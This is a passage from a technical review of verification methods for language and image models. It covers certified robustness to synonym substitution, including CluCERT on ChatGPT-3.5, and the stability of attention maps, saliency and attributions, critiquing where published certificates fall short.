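The certified rate depends on the size of the pools. On a convolutional network, it was 65.58% with pools of 20 words, 81.16% with pools of 100, and 65.13% with pools of 1,000. The rate fell with the largest pools because the copies no longer resembled the review. The pools contain words linked by chains of synonyms, and the meaning can drift along a chain, for example from "good" through "decent" and "passable" to "mediocre". If a whole chain fits into one pool, all its words have the same pool, and the smoothed classifier cannot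 distinguish between them. It is then robust to replacing "good" with "mediocre", a change that a review classifier should detect. The perturbation set comes from a synonym list based on word vectors and has the faults of such lists.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to reordering, inserting and deleting words, with a separate kind of noise for each. For synonyms, it makes close substitutes more likely than distant ones. Certified accuracy averaged 81.7% over three datasets, with BERT and a recurrent network. The method does not cover paraphrases of whole sentences. *AdaptDel* (2025) used random deletion at an adaptable rate, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applied smoothing to mixtures of perturbations.

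A simpler scheme, RanMASK, replaces random words with a mask symbol. Two sentences that differ in one word become identical whenever the mask covers that word, so the certificate only requires counting. But a sentence with many masked words is hard to classify. SelfDenoise first uses a language model to fill in the masked words, which improves accuracy but requires a great deal of computation.

### CluCERT and the clustering filter

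Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply this idea to ChatGPT-3.5, a model whose weights they could not inspect. Their motivating example is a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". A language model rated it positive, but rated it "mixed" when "polite" replaced "thoughtful". CluCERT works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method drops the least important ones. The airline sentence becomes "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers."
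2. The method keeps a random selection of the remaining words and replaces the others with synonyms. These come from the dictionary database WordNet, from nearby word vectors and from specialised word lists.
3. BERT turns each altered sentence into a vector. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and only the largest group survives. The experiments also use a similarity threshold, chosen separately for each task.
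4. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies the surviving sentences, and the majority decides.
5. A formula turns the vote into a radius, measured as a number of replaced words.

The formula depends on how often the random selection leaves out the words the attacker changed. Suppose a shortened sentence has ten words and each copy keeps three. If the attacker changes one word, 84 of the 120 possible selections leave that word out, so the change affects at most Δ = 30% of the copies. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because not every affected copy will change its label. With two classes, the certificate requires the top class's share of the vote to stay above one half after subtracting γΔ.

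The evaluation used 2,000 examples from each of three datasets and 1,000 altered sentences per example. The confidence level was 95%, which allows a false certificate in up to one case in twenty. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words. All methods worked on the shortened sentences.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
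| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The filter adds only 0.07 to 0.13 of a word. Looking up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model made the procedure about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, but the procedure still needs up to 1,000 calls to ChatGPT for one example, or two million for a dataset.

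Wang and colleagues also tested each defence by attacking the open model Vicuna. On film reviews, an attack that misspells and swaps words succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT, 44.6% against SelfDenoise and 52.3% against RanMASK.

### Does the filter capture "same meaning"?

The filter changes which copies are counted in the vote, but not the perturbation set, which contains every sentence that differs from the shortened one in at most the certified number of words. As with RanMASK, the new words can be anything, so the set is not limited to sentences with the same meaning. A radius of one around the airline sentence includes "thoughtless" as well as "polite". In a maths problem, it includes replacing "three" with "five", which normally changes the correct answer, so a valid certificate would prove that the model's answer does not depend on the number.

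A radius certified for a shortened sentence does not carry over to the text that the user typed. If an attacker replaces one word in the original text, the language model may rank the words differently, and the shortened sentence could then differ in several places.

The filter also weakens the proof. The formula bounds the vote over all copies, but CluCERT applies it to the vote over only the copies that survive the filter. Suppose 400 of 1,000 copies survive and the attacker's word appears in 300 copies. All 300 could be among the survivors, so the attack could change 75% of the votes that count, while the formula allows for at most 30%. The attacked sentence also produces its own copies and clusters. The theorem that clustering enlarges the radius assumes that clustering raises the share of the top class, so it cannot show that the filter helps.

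One problem that remains without the filter is that the proof treats two copies as identical when the changed word is among those replaced. This holds for masks, which hide the word completely, but the choice of synonym depends on the word being replaced. If "thoughtful" is changed to "rude", for example, one copy might contain "considerate" and the other "impolite". SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the two words' synonym pools overlap, but CluCERT as published does not.

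The second problem is that Wang and colleagues approximate γ by the top class's share of the vote, which assumes that keeping a particular word does not affect how ChatGPT labels the copy. This is surely wrong for the word that carries the sentiment. Suppose that, in the ten-word example, ChatGPT labels as positive all copies that keep "thoughtful" and 70% of the rest. The positive share is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. The approximation subtracts 0.79 × 0.3 = 0.24 and leaves 0.55, which is enough for a certificate. But an attacker who changes "thoughtful" could flip all of the 30% of copies that kept it, which would reduce the positive share to 0.49 and change the majority label.

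CluCERT's guarantee therefore also depends on BERT's output, which is unverified. Its radii are better read as estimates of robustness than as certificates, even at 95% confidence. A sound method could still use BERT as a filter, but the proof would have to account for how BERT's output changes with the input.

### Reaching large models without looking inside

The formula for sampling does not depend on the number of layers, so SAFER's proof for BERT would be equally valid for a model a thousand times larger. A provider could also offer such certificates without revealing any weights. In practice, the number of runs and the need for a short list of possible answers limit the method. A majority vote works for "positive" and "negative" or for a final number, but 1,000 freely written replies may all differ.

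Because the proof uses only the answers, two models that label every copy the same receive the same certificate, even if one attends to "thoughtful" and the other to the full stop. A smoothed transformer has a separate set of attention weights for each copy, and the vote counts only the labels, so there is no single set of weights to certify.

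## Does the model keep attending to the same things?

Certifying that a model's label stays the same does not show which parts of the input the model relies on. Munakata and colleagues darken a handwritten eight until nobody can read it. Their network still labels it "eight", even though the saliency map no longer follows the strokes. A verifier that checks only the label would count this whole range of brightness as robust.

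A toy classifier shows how this can happen. It receives two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6, and computes the score for "eight" as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) + 0.1. The only other class always scores 0, so "eight" wins by 0.9. Once both pixels are darkened by 0.4, the ReLU outputs zero, and darkening them further doesn't change the score. "Eight" still wins by 0.1, even if the image is completely black, because the constant 0.1 is always added to its score.

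People also use saliency maps to catch classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong part of a picture, such as one that tells huskies from wolves by the background. Munakata and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems should not accept correct answers reached this way.

### Comparing the actual map with the expected one

A saliency map should not always stay the same. If a digit moves one pixel to the right, the map should move with it, whereas a change in brightness should leave the map as it was. The definition therefore uses two functions. The function g changes the image according to the parameters θ, and g̃ changes the original map in the way one would expect. *Attention inconsistency* is the distance between the actual map and the expected one, added up over all classes j:

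ai(x; θ) = Σⱼ dist( mapⱼ(g(θ, x)), g̃(θ, mapⱼ(x)) )

Here mapⱼ(x) contains the derivative of class j's score with respect to each pixel, possibly after smoothing or taking absolute values. A range of parameters satisfies attention robustness if the inconsistency is at most a threshold δ for every parameter value in that range.

In the toy classifier, the map for "eight" is (1, 1) on the original image and (0, 0) once the ReLU outputs zero. The ℓ2 distance between the two maps is √2. With δ = 1, attention robustness holds only up to a darkening of 0.4, while the label stays the same under any darkening.

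### One linear region at a time

As long as no ReLU in a network switches between zero and a positive output, the class scores are linear functions of the pixels and their derivatives are constant. The verifier of Munakata and colleagues relies on this:

1. It places the perturbation in front of the classifier as extra layers, as Semantify-NN does.
2. Starting from the unchanged image, it records which ReLUs have positive outputs. All values of θ that give the same pattern form a region with flat sides.
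3. It computes the saliency map at one point, which gives the map for the whole region. If the expected map is fixed, the inconsistency is constant too. If the expected map moves with θ, the verifier finds the smallest and largest inconsistency by convex optimisation and by checking the ends of the region.
4. It switches one ReLU at a time to find the neighbouring regions, and repeats the calculation there.

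For the toy classifier, darkening by up to 1 passes through four regions. The ReLU in the score switches at 0.4, and the two pixels reach black at 0.6 and 0.8. Four saliency maps are therefore enough to check whether the classifier keeps attending to the same pixels at every amount of darkening up to 1.

Larger networks have too many regions to visit, so the main algorithm searches outwards until it finds a region where the property begins to fail, then follows that boundary. This saves time but leaves much of the interior unchecked, and Munakata and colleagues point out that the property can fail in pockets there. The boundary shows roughly how much change a network tolerates, but does not guarantee that the property holds everywhere inside it.

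The team tested the algorithm on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. For each network size, they took ten images from each dataset and applied three pairs of perturbations, chosen from brightness, translation and an added patch. This gives 60 runs per size, each with a two-hour limit and δ set to 3. The table shows how many of the 60 runs finished.

| Neurons | Label search finished | Map search finished | Map search ran out of time | Map search ran out of memory |
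|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 0 |
| 400 | 60 | 43 | 17 | 0 |
| 800 | 60 | 31 | 28 | 1 |
| 2,028 | 60 | 19 | 33 | 8 |
| 14,824 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 56 |

The map search takes longer partly because the inconsistency jumps from one region to the next. A search for the exact boundary could miss it, so the algorithm also visits regions where the inconsistency is only close to δ. The median running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons in both the label search and the map search. Munakata and colleagues conclude that the exact method cannot handle networks of practical size, such as VGG16, an image classifier from 2014.

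They also argue that checking attention robustness can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in the predicted label. They observed that a perturbation that badly damages the saliency map is more likely to cause an error when combined with a second one. This is plausible, since a network that has stopped responding to the digit may respond to a patch instead. But they support the claim with examples and don't count how often it holds.

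### What δ means

Munakata and colleagues admit that they have no clear criterion for choosing δ. Even a well-chosen δ would leave another problem, which is that the inconsistency in their experiments depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no prediction but multiplies every derivative by 10. The toy classifier's inconsistency would then rise from 1.41 to 14.1, well above the threshold of 3.

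A fixed δ is therefore a poor way to compare networks. The map search found a violation in 35 of 60 runs on networks with 100 neurons, and in only 3 on networks with 800. Some of the difference must come from the extra timeouts, but the larger networks may also have had smaller derivatives. The definition allows a filter that normalises the maps first, which would remove the dependence on scale. Someone would still have to decide how different two normalised maps can be before the network counts as attending to something else.

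### Why one point per region is not enough for a transformer

A transformer's input space cannot be divided into regions where the saliency map is constant. In the three-key example from the section on self-attention, the output is 0.575 and rises at a rate of 0.28 as the first score increases. That rate is 0.31 at the corner of the score box where the output is lowest, and 0.17 at the corner where the first attention weight is highest. The example has no ReLUs, so the rate changes only because the softmax is curved.

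Sparsemax would make the attention weights piecewise linear in the query-key products, but the argument would still fail, because the derivative of each product with respect to the query is the key, which also varies with the input.

A verifier would instead have to bound the derivatives over the whole perturbation set. For this it needs to know how fast they can change, which means working with second derivatives. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, published in 2023, follows this route for image classifiers without attention heads. There, Wang and Kong bound how far an *attribution*, a map of each pixel's importance, can move when the image changes by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm:

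‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ξ · ε

Here g is the attribution map, d is the change to the image, and ξ is the largest factor by which the map's derivative at x can stretch a small change. For a saliency map, that derivative is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. In an ordinary ReLU network, these second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so Wang and Kong replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation.

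The inequality assumes that the map changes linearly near the image. If a score equals x³, for example, its saliency is 3x², which changes at a rate of 6 at x = 1. For ε = 0.1, the inequality limits the change to 0.6, but the saliency rises from 3 at x = 1 to 3.63 at x = 1.1, a change of 0.63.

In the experiments, too, up to 6.2% of the attacked maps moved further than the ℓ2 bound allowed, depending on the dataset and the training method. Wang and Kong correct the bound for each image by measuring how far the map moves in the direction that should be worst. None of the attacked maps exceeded the corrected bound, but a measurement at one point doesn't prove that the bound holds across the rest of the ball. Their bound is therefore a useful estimate of how fragile a map is, but not a certificate.

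The perturbations were also small. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 radius was 0.1, which covers a uniform brightening of less than half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But a brightness change moves the image in only one direction, so a bound for brightness would not have to allow for the worst direction in the 3,072-dimensional input space.

Stronger guarantees for attributions exist. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), Wicker and colleagues certify that gradient-based explanations stay stable when the input or the model's parameters change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses random sampling to certify individual pixels of an attribution map and abstains on the others. Its five test models include the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The share of certified pixels generally fell as the radius around the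 image grew from 0.10 to 0.22, so these guarantees also concern small changes to an image.

### Certifying the attention weights themselves

Instead of saliency, one could check whether a transformer's attention weights stay stable. The intervals computed earlier for the three-key example already give this kind of guarantee, but a list of intervals for millions of weights would be hard to interpret, so researchers have looked for simpler properties.

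One form of robustness is that the most heavily weighted patches stay the same. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, require at least a share β of the top k entries of an attention vector to stay in the top k under any change to the image within a norm ball. With k = 10 and β = 0.8, at least eight of the ten most heavily weighted patches must remain in the top ten. Their method repeatedly adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to the transformer. The guarantee therefore applies to this randomised procedure and not to the original transformer.

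Hu and colleagues add a separate condition for the prediction, because the weights can change even when their ranking doesn't. For example, weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 rank three keys in the same order as weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the keys have values of 1, 0 and −1, the first set of weights gives an output of 0.15 and the second gives 0.86.

An explicit condition for a stable top key appears in Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They wanted test cases with a known correct answer, so they built small attention networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. For a given query, take the score of the top key minus that of a rival, and call this gap Δ. If every coordinate of every token can move by up to ε, the gap changes by at most εC, where

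C = √d · ‖M‖ · ( ‖x_top − x_rival‖ + 2‖x_query‖ ) + 2εd · ‖M‖

Here d is the number of coordinates per token, and M is the matrix that turns two token vectors into a score. If Δ is greater than εC for every query and every rival, each query keeps its top key.

Suppose that tokens have one coordinate, M is 1, the query token is 1, the top key's token is 3 and the rival's is 1. The gap is then 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2. For ε = 0.1, C is 4.2, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.42 and the top key stays on top. The smallest possible gap is 1.62, slightly more than the formula's lower bound of 1.58.

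Troxell and colleagues call this construction "fixed-ordering" attention, but the condition fixes only the top-ranked key, and the keys below it may still change order. Their proof that the label stays the same relies on a separate bound on how far the attention output can move and makes no real use of the ordering. Three of five verifiers solved all 17 instances of this type, and the other two could not process such networks. Those three verified only that the label stays the same, while Troxell and colleagues proved on paper that the top keys do.

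### Heads in trained language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify attention weights in models that learned from data. Researchers who study the inner workings of transformers often describe what a head does by looking at its attention on example sentences. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the description still holds when all the token vectors can move a little. They check three properties:

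- The head's most heavily weighted tokens stay the same.
- A chosen group of tokens always receives at least a given share of the attention.
- The entropy of the weights, which is low when a few tokens get most of the attention, stays within computed limits.

The second property is much easier to prove because the weights add up to one. In the three-key example, the lower limits of the first two weights add up to only 0.529. But the third weight never exceeds 0.212, so the first two always add up to at least 0.788.

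For the first property, the verifier can skip the softmax and compare scores, since the key with the highest score also has the highest weight. It represents the tokens with an extended zonotope that can contain products of symbols, such as β², which an ordinary zonotope has to replace with a new symbol. The query-key products therefore stay exact.

Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had labelled "duplicate-token heads". When a name occurs for the second time, such a head attends to its first occurrence. One head did this on all 60 unperturbed prompts and the other on 36. When each coordinate could move by 0.0005, they certified that the first head's top token would stay the same on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the second head on only one. They describe this as a difference in robustness that looking at single inputs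 cannot reveal. Some of the difference could arise because the bounds are looser for the second head, since GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before attention and the verifier can only approximate that step.

By the team's calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the movement needed to swap a token for its nearest neighbour. At 0.002, the verifier could not certify either of the two heads on any prompt.

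Results for later layers are less certain because they usually rely on an estimated error margin. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimates the error from samples, and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2 to get the margin. Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound, but the figures that use the sampled margin are estimates, although they held up against 450 attempts to find a counterexample. The paper also provides a formula with a proven margin, but it gives much looser bounds. On a small test transformer, the sampled margin was at most 1.33% of the proven one.

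### Five paraphrases

The same paper has come closest to verifying a transformer's attention when the wording changes. Instead of a ball, Zhang and colleagues used the region spanned by five paraphrases of a film-review sentence. They did this for three sets of paraphrases and compared the two heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT.

Both heads passed every test with a ball of radius 0.002, so those tests could not distinguish them. Over the paraphrase regions, the verifier certified a stable top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and in 0% to 57% for the other. These percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so they were probably calculated from seven token positions per sentence. The results show that the choice of perturbation set can change whether a head is judged stable, but the counts are too small to show much about how paraphrases affect attention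 in general.

The certificate also adds less than it seems to, because with only five paraphrases one can run the head on each and read off the exact attention weights. The region also contains all the mixtures between them, but most of these are not sentences anyone could type. Verifying the region would be worthwhile if it also contained many unlisted paraphrases, the property Casadio and colleagues measured for whole sentences.

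No published work appears to verify how the attention maps of a complete transformer respond to a semantic change, for text or for images. Two obstacles are running time and the lack of a specification for the expected map. When "decent" replaces "good", one would expect it to receive roughly the same attention. But "The film bored me" and "I nearly fell asleep watching it" have no words in common, so there is no obvious way to map the attention on "bored" to the second sentence. Munakata and colleagues state that their method cannot be used where the expected change to the map is undefined.

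Even for images, a robust model's attention map should sometimes change when the input is perturbed. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) reports that vision transformers cope well with naturally corrupted patches because little of their attention goes to those patches. When an attacker designs the patch, attention shifts towards it and the model makes a mistake. If dirt covers part of a road sign, attention should move away from the dirt, so a verifier that required the map to stay the same would reject the model that handles the dirt better.

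### Is a stable map a valid reason?

A linear classifier has the same saliency map for every image, since its derivatives are its weights. It therefore satisfies attention robustness perfectly under any change of brightness, whatever it has learned. If it tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, the verifier proves that it will keep relying on the snow. Attention robustness only compares a map with the original map, so a person still has to judge whether the original was any good.

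In transformers, too, an attention map can be stable while conveying almost nothing. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods, tested Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into a single map. Its maps for ViT-B/16 were highly stable but nearly flat, so they barely singled out any part of the picture. Their faithfulness score, which measures whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, was −0.023 (higher is better). The other methods also scored close to zero, so the low score may partly reflect the measure itself, but the flatness alone is enough to show that the maps conveyed very little.

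An older dispute concerns whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. Critics cite experiments, reviewed by Bastings and Filippova, in which very different weights gave the same prediction. This can happen because a head outputs a weighted sum of values. If two keys have the same value, any amount of attention can move from one to the other without changing the output. A verifier would then report unstable attention although nothing relevant had changed.

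Defenders reply that the weights are part of the calculation that produced the prediction, and that finding other weights with the same result does not make the actual ones irrelevant. This is fair, but it shows only that attention plays a role. Hu and colleagues assume more, that a vision transformer's attention already covers everything relevant to its prediction, and they prove stability without testing that assumption. Their guarantee is useful to someone who already trusts attention maps and worries about tampering, but it gives a sceptic no new reason to trust them.

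### Proving what the label depends on

Verification can also test the content of an explanation directly. *FAME* (2026) defines an *abductive explanation* as a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same label however the other features vary within the allowed distance. The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee.

For the toy classifier at the start of this section, the minimal explanation is the empty set. Neither pixel has to keep its value, because the label is "eight" for every possible image. The saliency map of the original image marked both pixels as equally important and didn't show that the label never changes.

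In *Don't Lie to Me!*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues use proven bounds to score the importance of pixels. They first let every pixel vary and use the bounds to compute how far a rival class could overtake the predicted one. Then they hold a group of pixels fixed and repeat the computation. The more the result drops, the more important the group is. They warn that an explanation can make sense to people and still be wrong about the model, and they see their method's advantage as covering the whole perturbation set instead of a sample.

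Loose bounds can distort these scores. The small network from the first section computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. If both inputs can move by 0.2, interval arithmetic gives a lowest margin of −0.2. Holding either input fixed raises this to 0.2, so both receive an importance of 0.4. But whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, the margin is 2x₂. Exact bounds would still give x₂ an importance of 0.4, but would give x₁ none. Fel and colleagues use tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

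Abductive explanations do not have this fault if the verifier is sound. A loose bound makes the set of features larger than necessary, but the set still guarantees the label. Small sets are hard to find, and Fel and colleagues describe early exact methods as limited to shallow networks and low-dimensional inputs.

Existing transformer verifiers could already produce such explanations for text. The verifier in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for example, lets chosen words of a sentence vary within a small distance and checks the model's output. One could hold "thoughtful" fixed, let every other word vary, and try to prove that the review stays positive. A proof would show that "thoughtful" is enough to keep the label positive within those limits, without interpreting the attention weights. But at the radii verifiers reach today,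 the other words could move only a fraction of the distance to their nearest synonyms.
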